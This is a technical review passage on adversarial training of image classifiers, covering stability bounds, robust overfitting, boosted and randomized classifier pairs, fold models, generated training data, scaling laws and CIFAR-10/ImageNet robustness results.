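Stability bounds depend on how training works. Suppose an algorithm trains two models on datasets that differ in one example. The algorithm is stable to within s if, for any input, the two models' losses differ by at most s on average. The expected gap between the loss on training data and the loss on new data is then at most s, because including an example in the training set changes the model's loss on it by at most s on average.

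Adversarial training is less stable than ordinary training because the worst perturbation can change abruptly. Two networks with almost identical weights may have their worst perturbations on opposite sides of the same image, and the next weight update then pushes the two networks apart. Xiao, Fan and colleagues (2022), in *Stability Analysis and Generalization Bounds of Adversarial Training*, worked out how these differences add up. If the loss is convex in the weights, then

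gap ≤ (2·L·L_z·ε + 2L²/n) · (sum of all step sizes).

L is an upper bound on how fast the loss changes with the weights, and L_z is an upper bound on how fast the gradient used for weight updates changes with the input. When ε is zero, this becomes the known bound for ordinary training, which shrinks as the training set grows. The new term does not shrink with more data. Xiao and colleagues obtained a similar bound without convexity, using step sizes that decrease over time.

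Suppose L and L_z are both 1, there are 50,000 training images, and the budget is 8/255. The first term in the bracket is then 0.063 and the second is 0.00004. After one epoch of 390 steps of size 0.1, the bound is about 2.4, more than the average loss from guessing among ten classes. The formula is far too loose to predict the gap in a real network, but it suggests which quantities matter.

It may also explain the shape of the curves found by Rice and colleagues. More training steps reduce the training loss but increase the bound on the gap, so the sum of the two falls and then rises. In experiments with a constant learning rate of 0.01 and budgets from 2/255 to 10/255, Xiao and colleagues found that robust accuracy on test images declined faster at larger budgets.

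Other recent stability results also concern the budget:

- *Data-Dependent Stability Analysis of Adversarial Training* (2024) discusses a bound with a term proportional to the training budget.
- Hosseini, Cao and Sayed (2025), in *Stability and Generalization of Adversarial Diffusion Training*, extend the analysis to networks of computers that train together without a central server. For convex losses, their bound grows with the budget and with the number of training steps, and experiments with logistic regression agreed.
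- *Towards Understanding Generalization of Federated Adversarial Learning* covers training spread over many participants who keep their own data. It concludes that stronger attacks can worsen generalisation, based on bounds that depend on the perturbation.

However, Wang and colleagues found that robust overfitting became milder again at budgets above about 10/255, while these bounds keep rising as the budget grows. *Benign Overfitting in Adversarial Training for Vision Transformers* (2026) proves that a close fit to the training data can be harmless for a two-layer version of the transformer, a network design now common for images as well as text. When the class signal is strong enough relative to the noise and the perturbation, the trained network can have almost no robust loss on its training data and still have a small robust error on new data. This guarantee does not hold at larger budgets.

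### Stability bounds and how well the attack searches

Three papers have results about the search itself, and they disagree about whether a more thorough one helps.

Xiao and colleagues allow for a training attack that misses the worst perturbation by up to Δ. This changes ε to ε + Δ in their bound, so a weaker attack gives a larger bound. They write that training with weak attacks also generalises worse in practice. However, Δ can be at most 2ε, so even the weakest attack only triples one term, and they concede that their bound does not really distinguish strong attacks from weak ones.

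Zhang, Wang and Arora measure the attack's shortfall in loss instead of distance. Their networks have two layers and two classes, with smooth activation functions and a large number of hidden units. If each attack comes within β of the highest possible loss, then after T steps of size η, changing one of the n training examples moves the weights by at most about

η√T + ηT/n + √(βηT),

apart from constant factors. Spending more computation on the attack reduces β and with it the last term. They conclude that a more precise attack gives better generalisation, and they make no assumption about the size of the budget or the distribution of the data.

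Cheng and colleagues reach the opposite conclusion for two weak attacks. One is a single step from a random starting point, and the other is "free" adversarial training, a method from Shafahi and colleagues that uses each batch several times in a row. Each backward pass gives the gradients for both the weights and the perturbation, and the trainer updates both at once. The perturbation carries over to the next repeat of the batch, so the attack never finishes its search against one fixed set of weights, whereas standard adversarial training completes the attack before each weight update.

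The idea that simultaneous updates might generalise better than separate ones comes from *Train simultaneously, generalize better* (2020), which analysed min-max training in general. It found little difference between the two for convex-concave problems, but a possible advantage for simultaneous updates on other problems.

For T updates on n examples, the bounds of Cheng and colleagues grow in proportion to

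- (T/n)^(λ/(λ+1)) for standard training
- T^(λ/(λ+1))/n for free training,

where λ is a constant that can differ between the two methods. If T equals n, the first bound does not shrink as the training set grows, but the second does. With 50,000 examples and λ = 1, free training's bound is 0.0045 times a constant. But λ can grow quickly with the number of repeats, and at λ = 9 the factor is already 0.34.

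The proofs assume a smooth loss and step sizes that shrink during training. For the two weak attacks, free and one-step, they also assume that the input gradient never gets too close to zero. Under these conditions, a small change in the weights causes only a limited change in the perturbations from these two attacks, but the change in a worst-case perturbation has no such limit.

This probably explains the disagreement with Zhang, Wang and Arora. Their bound must cover every attack that falls short by β, including those whose perturbations change abruptly from one update to the next, while Cheng and colleagues study weak attacks that change smoothly. Both results are also upper bounds, so a method with a higher bound may still have a smaller gap.

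### Standard and free training compared

Cheng and colleagues also trained 18-layer networks with these methods for 200 epochs at 8/255 and attacked them with PGD.

| Training method | CIFAR-10, training | CIFAR-10, test | CIFAR-100, training | CIFAR-100, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, 7 attack steps | 94.8% | 42.9% | 95.6% | 20.0% |
| Standard, 10 attack steps | 95.1% | 43.7% | 96.0% | 20.3% |
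| One step, random start | 81.4% | 38.9% | 70.3% | 17.3% |
| Free, 2 repeats | 37.9% | 28.2% | 36.9% | 15.0% |
| Free, 4 repeats | 63.7% | 46.3% | 52.9% | 22.4% |
| Free, 8 repeats | 55.6% | 48.2% | 36.7% | 24.9% |

Free training with eight repeats reduced the gap on CIFAR-10 from 51.4 points to 7.4 and achieved robust accuracy on test images 4.5 points higher than standard training. These networks also did better against an attack that uses no gradients, so gradient masking is unlikely to explain the improvement.

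The comparison probably overstates the advantage of free training. The very high training accuracies suggest that the standard networks were measured at the end of training, after robust overfitting had reduced their robustness on new data. A similar 18-layer network that Rice and colleagues trained with ten-step PGD reached 53.3% robust accuracy at its best point, well above 48.2%. The two projects used slightly different settings, but free training may mainly have avoided a decline that standard training can also avoid by stopping earlier.

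The results for TRADES are similar. TRADES overfitted less than standard training on CIFAR-10, with a gap of 35.3 points. A free version cut that gap to 11.4 points, but robust accuracy on test images fell from 50.4% to 49.8%.

The results also do not follow the bounds closely. Cheng and colleagues derived similar bounds for one-step and free training, but on CIFAR-10 one-step training had a gap of 42.5 points between robust accuracy on training and test images. Only free training with two repeats had lower robust accuracy on test images, and its gap was just 9.7 points because it also did poorly on the training images.

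The two standard rows best isolate the effect of a more thorough search because they differ only in the number of attack steps. Going from seven steps to ten raised robust accuracy on test images by 0.8 points on CIFAR-10 and 0.3 on CIFAR-100, and changed the gap by half a point or less. A third comparison used "friendly" adversarial training, which adapts the number of attack steps to each image, and also varied the training budget. On CIFAR-10, robust accuracy on test images was 43.7% with standard training, 44.1% with friendly training at a budget of 8/255, and 46.3% with friendly training at 16/255, so most of the gain came with the larger budget.

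### Smoother attacks

Tian and Mao (2025) trace the instability to PGD's use of only the gradient's sign at each step. If the gradient for a pixel value changes from +0.0001 to −0.0001, the attack moves that value by a full step in the opposite direction. A tiny change in the weights can therefore produce a very different perturbation. Their bound on the gap grows with this sensitivity, which they call expansiveness.

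They tested the idea by replacing the sign with tanh(γ·gradient), which rises smoothly from −1 to +1. A very large γ makes it almost identical to the sign, while a smaller γ makes the transition more gradual. The rest of the training stayed the same, so the experiment isolates the effect of changing the attack.

A CIFAR-10 network showed the usual robust overfitting after epoch 100 with γ = 100,000, but not with γ = 10. The gap between training and test error narrowed steadily as γ fell, with a similar pattern on CIFAR-100 and SVHN. Clean error on the CIFAR-10 test images also fell.

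But the smoother attack was also weaker, and networks trained on it were still vulnerable to ordinary PGD, even on their own training images. Using the raw gradient, without the sign, kept the generalisation gap small throughout training but left high error under ordinary PGD on both training and test images. In these experiments, a smaller gap came with a larger missed error.

Tian and Mao also tried a family of attacks that lies between changing one pixel value at a time and changing every pixel value by the same amount, as ordinary PGD does. Nearly all of them produced gaps of more than 30 points, and the gap tended to be larger for attacks closer to ordinary PGD, the strongest of the family. Because smoothness and strength changed together here and in the tanh experiment, neither experiment shows whether a thorough attack could also be stable.

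## How a fixed first classifier changes the second one's training data

In BARRE, MRBoost and Boosted Adversarial Training, the second classifier trains on the same images as the first. The first has already spent many epochs learning to resist attacks on those images, and it is usually much more robust on them than on new ones. The gap was more than 50 points for Cheng and colleagues' standard CIFAR-10 networks.

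The second classifier therefore trains alongside a first classifier that fails much less often on the training images than it will on new ones. The failures that remain are probably also of a different kind, because long training has removed those that training can fix. If the second classifier is meant to compensate for the first one's failures, it learns to do so from an unrepresentative sample of them.

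This argument is inferred from the behaviour of single classifiers. No experiment described so far tests it directly by comparing second classifiers that differ only in whether the first classifier had already trained on their training images. Dbouk and Shanbhag reduce the problem in BARRE by keeping each network's best saved copy instead of its last one, but even that copy is probably more robust on its training images than on new ones.

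### A worked example

Suppose an attacker can fool the first classifier on 10% of the 50,000 training images, but on 50% of new images. The table shows how many examples the second classifier can learn from under three schemes.

| The second classifier trains on | Training images | Images where the first fails | The same count if the images were new to the first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stored attacks on all images | 50,000 | 5,000 | 25,000 |
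| Joint attacks on all images | 50,000 | 5,000 | 25,000 |
| Only the images where the first fails | 5,000 | 5,000 | 25,000 |

With stored attacks, 45,000 of the altered images come from attacks that failed. They show the second classifier little about the first one's weaknesses.

Joint attacks are recomputed against both classifiers, so the second can still learn from every image to resist attacks on itself. But no perturbation fools both classifiers on the 45,000 images where the first resists attack, and training on these images is much like ordinary adversarial training of the second classifier alone. The second can learn to resist perturbations that also fool the first only from the other 5,000 images. A batch of 128 contains about 13 of these instead of 64.

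The third scheme suffers most. The second classifier has to learn ten classes from about 500 images each, all of them difficult.

Giving the 5,000 images more weight would correct their share of the training, but it would not add the kind of image that is missing. Suppose the first classifier would fail on these images whether or not it had trained on them. Images like them then account for 10 of the 50 percentage points in its failure rate on new images. The other 40 points come from images that fool it only because it has not trained on them, and the second classifier's training set has no examples of this kind.

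The mismatch also makes the pair look more robust on training images than it is on new ones. Suppose either classifier can block an input, and the second blocks half of the attacks that fool the first, on training and new images alike. If the first fails on 10% of training images and 50% of new ones, the pair fails on 5% and 25%. The whole gap comes from the first classifier, because the second blocks the same share of attacks on both sets.

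A randomized pair has a further problem if the trainer chooses the odds on the training images, because those odds may not suit new images. Suppose the first classifier's risk on the training images is 0.10 and the second's is 0.25, and on 5% of those images the attacker can fool either classifier but never both at once. By the two-classifier theorem, it is then best to use the first classifier every time. If the corresponding figures on new images are 0.50, 0.52 and 6%, equal odds are better, with a risk of 0.48 instead of 0.50.

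Odds chosen on training images have sometimes worked well on new ones. For three of the MRBoost sets that Dbouk and Shanbhag tested, these odds raised robust accuracy on test images by 0.9 to 1.6 points compared with equal odds. But each of these sets had one or two members so weak that almost any sample of images would have shown it.

### Held-out predictions in stacked generalisation

Stacked generalisation, which David Wolpert proposed in 1992, has a similar, long-known problem. In this method, a second-level model learns how to combine the predictions of several first-level models. If the first-level models make those predictions on their own training examples, the second-level model learns to rely on whichever one memorises best.

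A nearest-neighbour model is the extreme case. It gives each input the label of the most similar training example, so on its own training data it matches each example to itself and is always right, even if it does poorly on new data.

Wolpert's remedy was to use held-out predictions. The trainer leaves out part of the data, fits the first-level models on the rest, and records their predictions on the part left out. The trainer repeats this until every example has a held-out prediction, then fits the second-level model on those predictions and refits the first-level models on all the data.

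The theoretical cascade of Blum and colleagues avoids the mismatch by drawing fresh data for every classifier, though this requires more data. The algorithm keeps only the inputs that the earlier classifiers leave uncovered, so each new classifier trains on a fair sample of them. If such inputs become too rare to find, the algorithm stops, because little is left to cover.

Their bound on the number of examples is 4Tm/r, where T is the number of rounds, m is the number of examples that one round needs, and r is the target robust error. With the 30 rounds and 10% target of the earlier example, the bound is 1,200m, or six million images if one round needs 5,000. This is a worst case, and a variant of the algorithm can use unlabelled data if the learner tolerates some wrong labels. Still, the 50,000 images of CIFAR-10 are too few to run the algorithm as described.

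### Splitting the data

The simplest substitute is to train the first classifier on half of the images and the second on the other half. In the example, the first classifier would fail on at least 12,500 of the second's 25,000 images, and probably more, because it was trained on less data. This takes less computation than training both on all the images, but each classifier gets only half of the data, and robust learning needs more data than ordinary learning.

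Fold models avoid most of that loss and are closer to Wolpert's method:

1. Divide the images into k equal folds.
2. For each fold, train a separate model on all the other folds.
3. Train the first classifier on all the images, and freeze it for use in the final pair.
4. Train the second classifier on all the images. When attacking an image, replace the first classifier with the fold model that did not train on that image.

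Each of the k fold models trains on (k − 1)/k of the data, so training all of them takes k − 1 times as much computation as training the first classifier. The table lists forward-and-backward passes per image, assuming a ten-step attack and 100 epochs per network.

| Number of folds | Images per fold model | Extra passes | Total for the pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0 | 3,200 |
| 2 | 25,000 | 1,100 | 4,300 |
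| 5 | 40,000 | 4,400 | 7,600 |
| 10 | 45,000 | 9,900 | 13,100 |

Using five folds more than doubles the compute needed to train a pair of classifiers. Adding a third classifier takes still more, because the second one has now trained on every image too, so the trainer would also need a separate second classifier for each fold.

Fold models also have a drawback that stacking mostly avoids. They are different networks from the frozen one whose weaknesses the second classifier has to cover, and perturbations transfer only partly between networks, as the transfer test by Mądry and colleagues showed. Using fold models therefore means attacking a similar network on images it hasn't seen instead of the actual frozen network on images it was trained on, and it isn't obvious which is better. Folds also don't stop the second classifier from overfitting to its own training images.

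### Shrinking training sets in certified cascades

The cascades of Wong and colleagues follow the third scheme but use certificates instead of attacks. The removal step drops every image whose predicted label is certified, even if that label is wrong.

The paper does not state how many images remain at each stage, but the error rates give a rough upper limit. The table assumes that the single network in the paper's results was also the first in the cascade, and that it certified training images at least as often as test images. The last column is the share of the first network's robust errors on test images that later networks turned into correct, certified answers.

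| Network and budget | Training images left for the second network | Errors recovered by later networks |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST small, 0.1 | at most 3,000 of 60,000 | 37% |
| MNIST large, 0.1 | at most 2,200 of 60,000 | 7% |
| CIFAR-10 small, 2/255 | at most 26,400 of 50,000 | 25% |
| CIFAR-10 large, 2/255 | at most 23,300 of 50,000 | 17% |

The large MNIST network has about two million parameters, so it could easily memorise 2,200 digits, and its successors recovered almost nothing. The small network, with 166,000 parameters, did much better. Certified networks can overfit. When Wong and colleagues widened an MNIST network, its provable error fell to 4.79% and then rose to 5.27% at the largest width, which they attributed to overfitting.

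The small networks also recovered a larger share at the two larger budgets, 0.3 and 8/255. But with a Euclidean limit on the perturbation, the difference almost vanished on MNIST and reversed on CIFAR-10, where the small cascade recovered 7% and the large one 16%. The pattern is suggestive at best, because a large first network may also leave harder images for the second.

A direct check would compare each later network's error on its own training images with its error on the test images that reach it. Wong and colleagues plot each network's training error but the test error of the whole cascade up to that stage, so their curves do not allow this comparison.

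### Held-out robustness at each stage of boosting

Zhang and colleagues report robust accuracy on test images, but not training images, after adding each network. Their most useful comparison here is between training the new network with its own loss and training it with the loss of the whole set's averaged output.

The mismatch should do more harm in the second version. If the first classifier is confidently right about an attacked image, the averaged output already has a low loss, and the second classifier has little to correct. This would happen often on images the first classifier has memorised, and less often on new ones. The table shows how much the second classifier changed robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 test images, in percentage points.

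| Method and starting weights | Trained on its own loss | Trained on the averaged output's loss |
|---|---|---|
| RobBoost, random | −0.38 | −1.10 |
| RobBoost, copied from the first | −0.13 | −0.84 |
| MRBoost, random | +0.85 | +0.49 |
| MRBoost, copied from the first | +1.05 | +0.91 |

The second network did worse with the averaged loss than with separate losses in all four comparisons, as expected from the mismatch. With RobBoost, adding the second network this way also made the set less robust than the first network alone. But the averaged loss would give the second network less to learn even if the first had memorised nothing. And when RobBoost used five networks started from random weights, robust accuracy was 0.9 points higher with the averaged loss than with separate losses.

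The results do not show that copying the first network's weights makes matters worse, even though the second network inherits whatever the first has memorised. With five networks, copying changed robust accuracy by between −0.01 and +0.53 points compared with random weights. This is a weak test, because a randomly started network also has 100 epochs to memorise the same images, and each new network begins at a high learning rate, which may well erase much of what it inherited.

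BARRE also copies weights, and its later members are less robust when tested alone. The table gives the difference between the first and fourth members' robust accuracy on test images, calculated from Dbouk and Shanbhag's results.

| Network | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20 | −2.9 points | −0.6 points |
| MobileNetV1 | −6.6 points | −4.8 points |
| ResNet-18 | −5.6 points | −6.2 points |

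ResNet-20 is the smallest of the three and probably fits its training images least closely, so the mismatch could explain why its later members lose least. But there are at least two other possible explanations. The fourth member has effectively trained for 400 epochs on the same images, and the joint attack targets all four networks, so it may be weaker against the newest. Independently trained networks showed no such decline, which suggests that something about training in sequence causes it but doesn't identify what.

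### An experiment that would isolate the effect

A fair test would keep the first classifier, the attack and the amount of data the same, and vary only whether the second classifier's training images were ones the first had trained on.

Divide the CIFAR-10 training set at random into 25,000 "red" and 25,000 "blue" images. Train a first classifier on the red images and freeze it. Then train four second classifiers, all from random weights, so that none inherits anything from the first:

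| | Trains on red images | Trains on blue images |
|---|---|---|
| **Joint attacks on both classifiers** | Pair 1 | Pair 2 |
| **Attacks on the second classifier alone** | Pair 3 | Pair 4 |

Pair 2 has an advantage over pair 1 that has nothing to do with the mismatch, because its two classifiers have learned from 50,000 different images between them instead of 25,000. Pairs 3 and 4 measure that advantage, since their second classifiers train without any reference to the first. The effect of the mismatch on test images is therefore

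(robust accuracy of pair 2 − pair 1) − (robust accuracy of pair 4 − pair 3).

If the four pairs scored 46.0%, 47.5%, 45.0% and 45.7%, for example, the effect would be 1.5 − 0.7 = 0.8 points.

The tester should also measure how often the first classifier fails on red and blue images, and repeat the experiment with two frozen copies of it, one from when it was most robust and one from the end of training. The copy from the end of training should have the larger mismatch, and therefore the larger effect. Finding the most robust point doesn't require the test images. When Rice and colleagues chose a stopping point using 1,000 held-out training images, robust error on the test images was 46.9%, compared with 46.7% at the point where it was lowest.

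With a ten-step attack and 100 epochs per network, one run takes about a quarter of the computation of a five-member BARRE set. The run would need repeating with several random splits, because a robust accuracy near 50%, measured on 10,000 test images, has a standard error of about half a point, and joint training added only 0.2 to 1.8 points to BARRE's sets. If the effect stayed near zero even for the copy from the end of training, fold models would not be worth the computation they require.

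## Early stopping, weight averaging, more data and larger models

Fold models work around the problem that the first classifier is more robust on its training images than on new ones. A trainer can also reduce this difference, called the robust generalisation gap, directly in each classifier. In a pair, this also makes the first classifier's failures in training more like its failures on new images.

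The table shows how much several measures add to robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 test images, under AutoAttack at 8/255. The first two rows come from the 18-layer networks in *Balance, Imbalance, and Rebalance*. The figures for generated images come from *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (Huang, Chen and Lin, 2026), and the rest come from *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness* (Wu, Song and colleagues, 2025). The networks and training recipes differ, so the gains cannot be added together.

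| Measure | Without | With | Added cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early stopping | 42.31% | 47.51% | Attacks on a small validation set |
| Weight averaging, on top of early stopping | 47.51% | 49.89% | One more copy of the weights |
| Label smoothing | 70.52% | 71.07% | None |
| A million generated images | 55.27% | 63.35% | Twice the epochs, plus making the images |
| Larger network | 71.31% | 72.17% | 3.3 times the computation |
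| Longer training | 71.31% | 72.52% | 3 times the computation |

### Stopping early and averaging the weights

To stop early, the trainer sets aside some training images, attacks them after every epoch, and keeps the copy of the network that classifies the attacked images most accurately. Accuracy on clean validation images is no use for this, because it can keep rising while robustness falls.

DM-AT, a widely used recipe that Zekai Wang and others published in 2023, sets aside 1,024 images and attacks them with 40 PGD steps each epoch. This takes about 41,000 forward-and-backward passes, compared with 550,000 for training on 50,000 images with a ten-step attack, so the checks add roughly 7% to the computation. Stopping at the best point saves all the epochs that would have followed. It also preserves the 5.2 points of robustness in the table, which the network would otherwise have lost,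 but it does not raise peak robustness.

Weight averaging does raise it. After each update, the trainer adjusts a running average of the weights:

average ← τ · average + (1 − τ) · current weights.

With a typical τ of 0.995, the average mostly reflects the last few hundred updates. The trainer attacks and updates the current weights as usual, but deploys the average. Each update partly fits the quirks of one batch, and averaging tends to cancel these quirks. It does not prevent robust overfitting, and the averaged network in the table still lost about six points by the end of training because the weights being averaged were getting worse.

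### Smoothing the labels and the loss surface

Label smoothing takes some probability from the correct class and spreads it evenly over all classes. With ten classes and a smoothing of 0.1, the correct class gets 0.91 and every other class gets 0.01. If one-hot labels are too confident for attacked images, as Dong and colleagues argue, smoothing should reduce the need to memorise. Wu and colleagues gained about half a point from it, and the amount of smoothing hardly mattered between 0.1 and 0.4. Their network had 50 million generated images to learn from and was unlikely to overfit, so the benefit may well be larger on a small training set.

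Adversarial weight perturbation (AWP) attacks the weights as well as the images. After generating the adversarial examples, the trainer moves the weights a short distance in the direction that raises the loss, computes the gradient there, and applies it to the original weights. This favours weights that keep the loss low when they change slightly. AWP adds about one pass per update, so training with a ten-step attack takes 12 passes per update instead of 11.

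*Robust Alignment* (2026) lists an 18-layer network trained with AWP at 50.09% accuracy under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10 and 25.16% on CIFAR-100. Its comparison includes no plainly trained network, but similar networks trained with early stopping alone in *Balance, Imbalance, and Rebalance* scored 2.6 points lower on CIFAR-10 and 0.3 points lower on CIFAR-100, so AWP seems to help mainly on CIFAR-10.

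Data augmentation randomly changes the training images, for instance by cropping them or blending two together, and adds almost no computation. Rice and colleagues tried several kinds, along with standard penalties on the weights, and found that none of them alone did much better than early stopping.

### Generated images

More data helps much more than any of these. DM-AT gets the extra data from a diffusion model, a network that learns to turn random noise into images by removing the noise in small steps. The diffusion model trains only on the CIFAR-10 images used to train the classifier. It produces millions of labelled images, which the trainer mixes with the real ones, usually about four generated images to each real one.

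Huang and colleagues collected results for different amounts of generated data. All the networks are WideResNets, and the numbers in each name are the depth and width, in that order.

| Network | Generated images | Epochs | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 34-10 | None | 200 | 84.62% | 55.27% |
| 28-10 | 1 million | 400 | 91.12% | 63.35% |
| 28-10 | 1 million | 800 | 91.43% | 63.96% |
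| 28-10 | 20 million | 2,400 | 92.44% | 67.31% |
| 70-16 | 50 million | 2,000 | 93.25% | 70.69% |

With more data, clean accuracy rises along with robustness, whereas a larger training budget lowers clean accuracy. Doubling the epochs on the same million images added 0.6 points. Going to 20 million images and tripling the epochs added another 3.4 points, so new images probably matter more than extra passes over the same ones. On ImageNet at 4/255, four million generated images added 4.9 points for one network design and 3.3 for another.

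A network trained only on generated images can be almost as robust as one trained on a mixture of real and generated images. Wu and colleagues varied the share of generated images and tested each network with 40-step PGD. Robust accuracy was 56.85% with real images only, 73.77% with nine generated images for every real one (the best mixture), and 73.56% with generated images only. They trained for 1,000 epochs without early stopping, which lowers the robust accuracy of a network trained on only 50,000 real images, so the advantage of using generated images is smaller than the 17-point gap.

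It is odd that this works, since the diffusion model was trained only on the same 50,000 images. The generated data presumably helps partly because a classifier cannot easily memorise tens of millions of images. Huang and colleagues also point to earlier evidence that generated images are easier to classify than real ones, and they doubt that image quality is the main reason the generated data helps.

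They also used the diffusion model to penalise the classifier when its internal features for an attacked image differed from the diffusion model's features for the original. On CIFAR-10 this added 2.4 points without generated images and between 0.6 and 1.3 with them. When they replaced the diffusion model with a similar network trained to classify noisy images, robust accuracy dropped below the level reached with no penalty. Training on noise is therefore not enough, and learning to generate images seems to matter.

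A classifier can have a small gap between its robust accuracy on training and test images without being very robust. *Adaptive Causal Alignment for High-Confidence Adversarial Training* compared its own method with an earlier one on CIFAR-100 with 50,000 generated images added. Its method reduced the gap from 14.32 points to 2.51, but raised accuracy under AutoAttack by only 5.2 points, to 36.20%. Much of the reduction therefore probably came from lower robust accuracy on the training images.

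### Weak attacks first, strong attacks later

Varying the attack during training can also save computation. Schedules that start with a weak attack and gradually strengthen it hardly raise robustness under AutoAttack, but they may be worth using if they reach the same robustness with less computation.

*Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2024) introduced AdvXL, which does this for ImageNet. It trains for a long time on small images with a one-step attack, then briefly on full-size images with a three-step attack. The table shows how the number of attack steps in each stage affected a mid-sized vision transformer's robustness to 20-step PGD.

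| Steps in the long first stage | Steps in the short second stage | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 75.0% | 50.6% |
| 1 | 2 | 73.2% | 52.3% |
| 1 | 3 | 73.0% | 52.5% |
| 2 | 3 | 72.1% | 52.6% |
| 3 | 3 | 71.8% | 52.5% |

Extra attack steps in the first stage doubled the computation without improving robustness, while extra steps in the second stage added about two points. The stronger attack seems to be needed only at the end of training. This comparison used only PGD, and differences of a few tenths of a point might disappear under AutoAttack. The largest AdvXL networks set records under AutoAttack, so the approach itself works against that attack too.

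Another schedule, "friendly" adversarial training, stops the attack on each image as soon as the network misclassifies it, or a few steps later. Cheng and colleagues included it in their comparison. It saves the most computation early in training, when one or two steps fool the network on most images. On CIFAR-10, at the usual budget and under PGD, it beat standard training by 0.4 points. That difference is too small to show a lasting gain in robustness, so the saved computation is the better reason to use it.

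A weak training attack is not enough by itself, however. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) measured how much computation it takes to defend text classifiers of different sizes, using a training attack that grew from 8 to 64 iterations. With a weaker training attack based on random tokens, none of the classifiers reached the target of at most 10% successful attacks.

### Dividing a fixed amount of computation

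Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, asked how a trainer should divide computation between a larger network and more data. They trained CIFAR-10 networks of eight sizes, from 6 to 316 million parameters, on 5 to 100 million generated images of varying quality. They then fitted the loss on attacked test images with

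loss = A/N^α + B/D^β + E,

where N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training images, and E is the loss that remains however large both become. B and E depend on image quality.

With good images, the best network size grows roughly as the 0.48 power of the computation, and the best number of images as the 0.52 power. With ten times the computation, the network should therefore be three times as large and trained on slightly more than three times as many images. With the worst images, the powers are 0.73 and 0.27, so most of the extra computation should go into a larger network.

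By this measure, the previous record holder was too large for its data. It had 267 million parameters and scored 70.69% under AutoAttack. A network with 79 million parameters, trained with the same computation on more images, scored 71.59%. The best network used more computation and reached 73.71%.

These laws leave out the strength of the training attack, because every run used ten attack steps. AdvXL comes closest to comparing attack steps with data. Doubling the computation by adding attack steps in the first stage brought no gain, while doubling it through a longer run on a larger dataset raised robust accuracy from 56.1% to 58.3%. The two tests used networks of different sizes, so the comparison is rough, but it favours data over attack steps. AdvXL also shows that larger networks need more data to improve robustness. The largest network in the comparison did no better than the next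 largest when trained on ImageNet alone (54.8% and 55.0%), but led by 2.2 points when trained on ImageNet-21K, which has ten times as many images.

Bartoldson and colleagues also predict that robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 will level off near 90%, even with perfect generated images. Reaching that level would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, roughly a billion times as many as their best network needed.

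To find out why, they looked at the 2,629 attacked test images that fooled that network. Three members of the team and GPT-4 tried to classify them. They judged that 727 no longer clearly showed the labelled object, and some of these convincingly showed a different one. Without those 727 images, the network's score rises to 79.49%. Assuming the people would have classified every other image correctly, their average accuracy would be 90.46%, close to the predicted ceiling. Three researchers are a small sample, but the result suggests that a budget of 8/255 is large enough to change what some images depict. Early tests suggested that training attacks create such images too, which would support the idea that robust overfitting comes partly from wrong labels.

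### The best results on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet

The table compares the top RobustBench entries, as Bunzel recorded them in July 2026, with the best results published outside that leaderboard, from Wu and colleagues for the two CIFAR datasets and from AdvXL for ImageNet. Each cell gives accuracy under AutoAttack, then clean accuracy.

| Dataset and budget | RobustBench, July 2026 | Outside the leaderboard |
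|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 75.28%, 93.6% | 74.97%, 95.76% |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 | 44.78%, 75.13% | 44.07%, 82.45% |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | 62.12%, 78.80% | 71.0%, 83.9% |

The highest figures are 75.28% for CIFAR-10 and 71.0% for ImageNet. Both date from 2024, as does the newest model on the leaderboard. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) still ranks Bartoldson and colleagues' 73.71% network first on CIFAR-10, probably because it used an older copy of the leaderboard.

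MeanSparse, which modifies a network after adversarial training, holds all three leaderboard records. It suppresses small deviations of each internal feature from its average, on the theory that these deviations carry much of the perturbation and little useful information. Such an operation can cause gradient masking, and AutoAttack is not adapted to it, so MeanSparse's narrow lead on the CIFAR datasets deserves some caution.

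AdvXL's lead on ImageNet is too large for such doubts to matter much. AdvXL used a network with a billion parameters, a dataset of more than a billion captioned web images, and about 15 times the computation of the previous record. For CIFAR-10, Wu and colleagues trained a large vision transformer for 10,000 epochs, which took about 16 times the computation of their smaller baseline.

Pairs of classifiers are mostly missing from these standings. RobustBench excludes defences that use randomness when they classify an image, which rules out BARRE and every other randomized ensemble. One deterministic combination, MixedNUTS, is included. It blends the outputs of a robust and an ordinary classifier, and has the highest clean accuracy of the 98 CIFAR-10 models, at 95.2%.

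### Learning to resist new attacks in sequence

These figures all cover a single kind of attack. If attackers later find another kind, the operator may want to train the existing network further instead of starting again. In *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training*, Dai, Cianfarani and colleagues (2025) tested whether the network stays robust to the first kind after this further training.

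They trained a CIFAR-10 network against perturbations of limited Euclidean size, then introduced three more attacks one at a time, fine-tuning the network for ten epochs after each. The second attack moves pixels slightly, the third changes each pixel value by up to the usual limit of 8/255, and the fourth shifts the colours. Some versions added a penalty on how far an attack can move the network's scores from their values on the clean image. They used this penalty because they prove that the difference between a network's losses under two attacks is at most a constant times the sum of how far each attack can move the scores, plus a term for the limited sample.

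The first two columns show how well the network still resisted an older attack after training on a newer one. The third shows the share of test images that the network classified correctly under all four attacks at the end of training.

| Fine-tuning on | Euclidean, after the second attack | Moved pixels, after the third | All four | Total hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The newest attack | 45.45% | 11.17% | 2.49% | 16.1 |
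| The newest attack, with penalty | 62.22% | 47.33% | 19.2% | 27.9 |
| One known attack per batch | 57.88% | 48.07% | 29.44% | 15.7 |
| One known attack per batch, with penalty | 59.18% | 61.55% | 34.92% | 26.9 |
| The worst known attack on each image | 57.07% | 56.68% | 36.02% | 26.8 |

Before any fine-tuning, accuracy under the Euclidean attack was about 70%. Training on the newest attack alone lowered it by about 24 points, and the penalty reduced that drop to less than eight points. How much the network forgets depends on how similar the attacks are. Training on the third attack brought accuracy under the Euclidean attack back to 70.53%, but the network lost most of its resistance to moved pixels.

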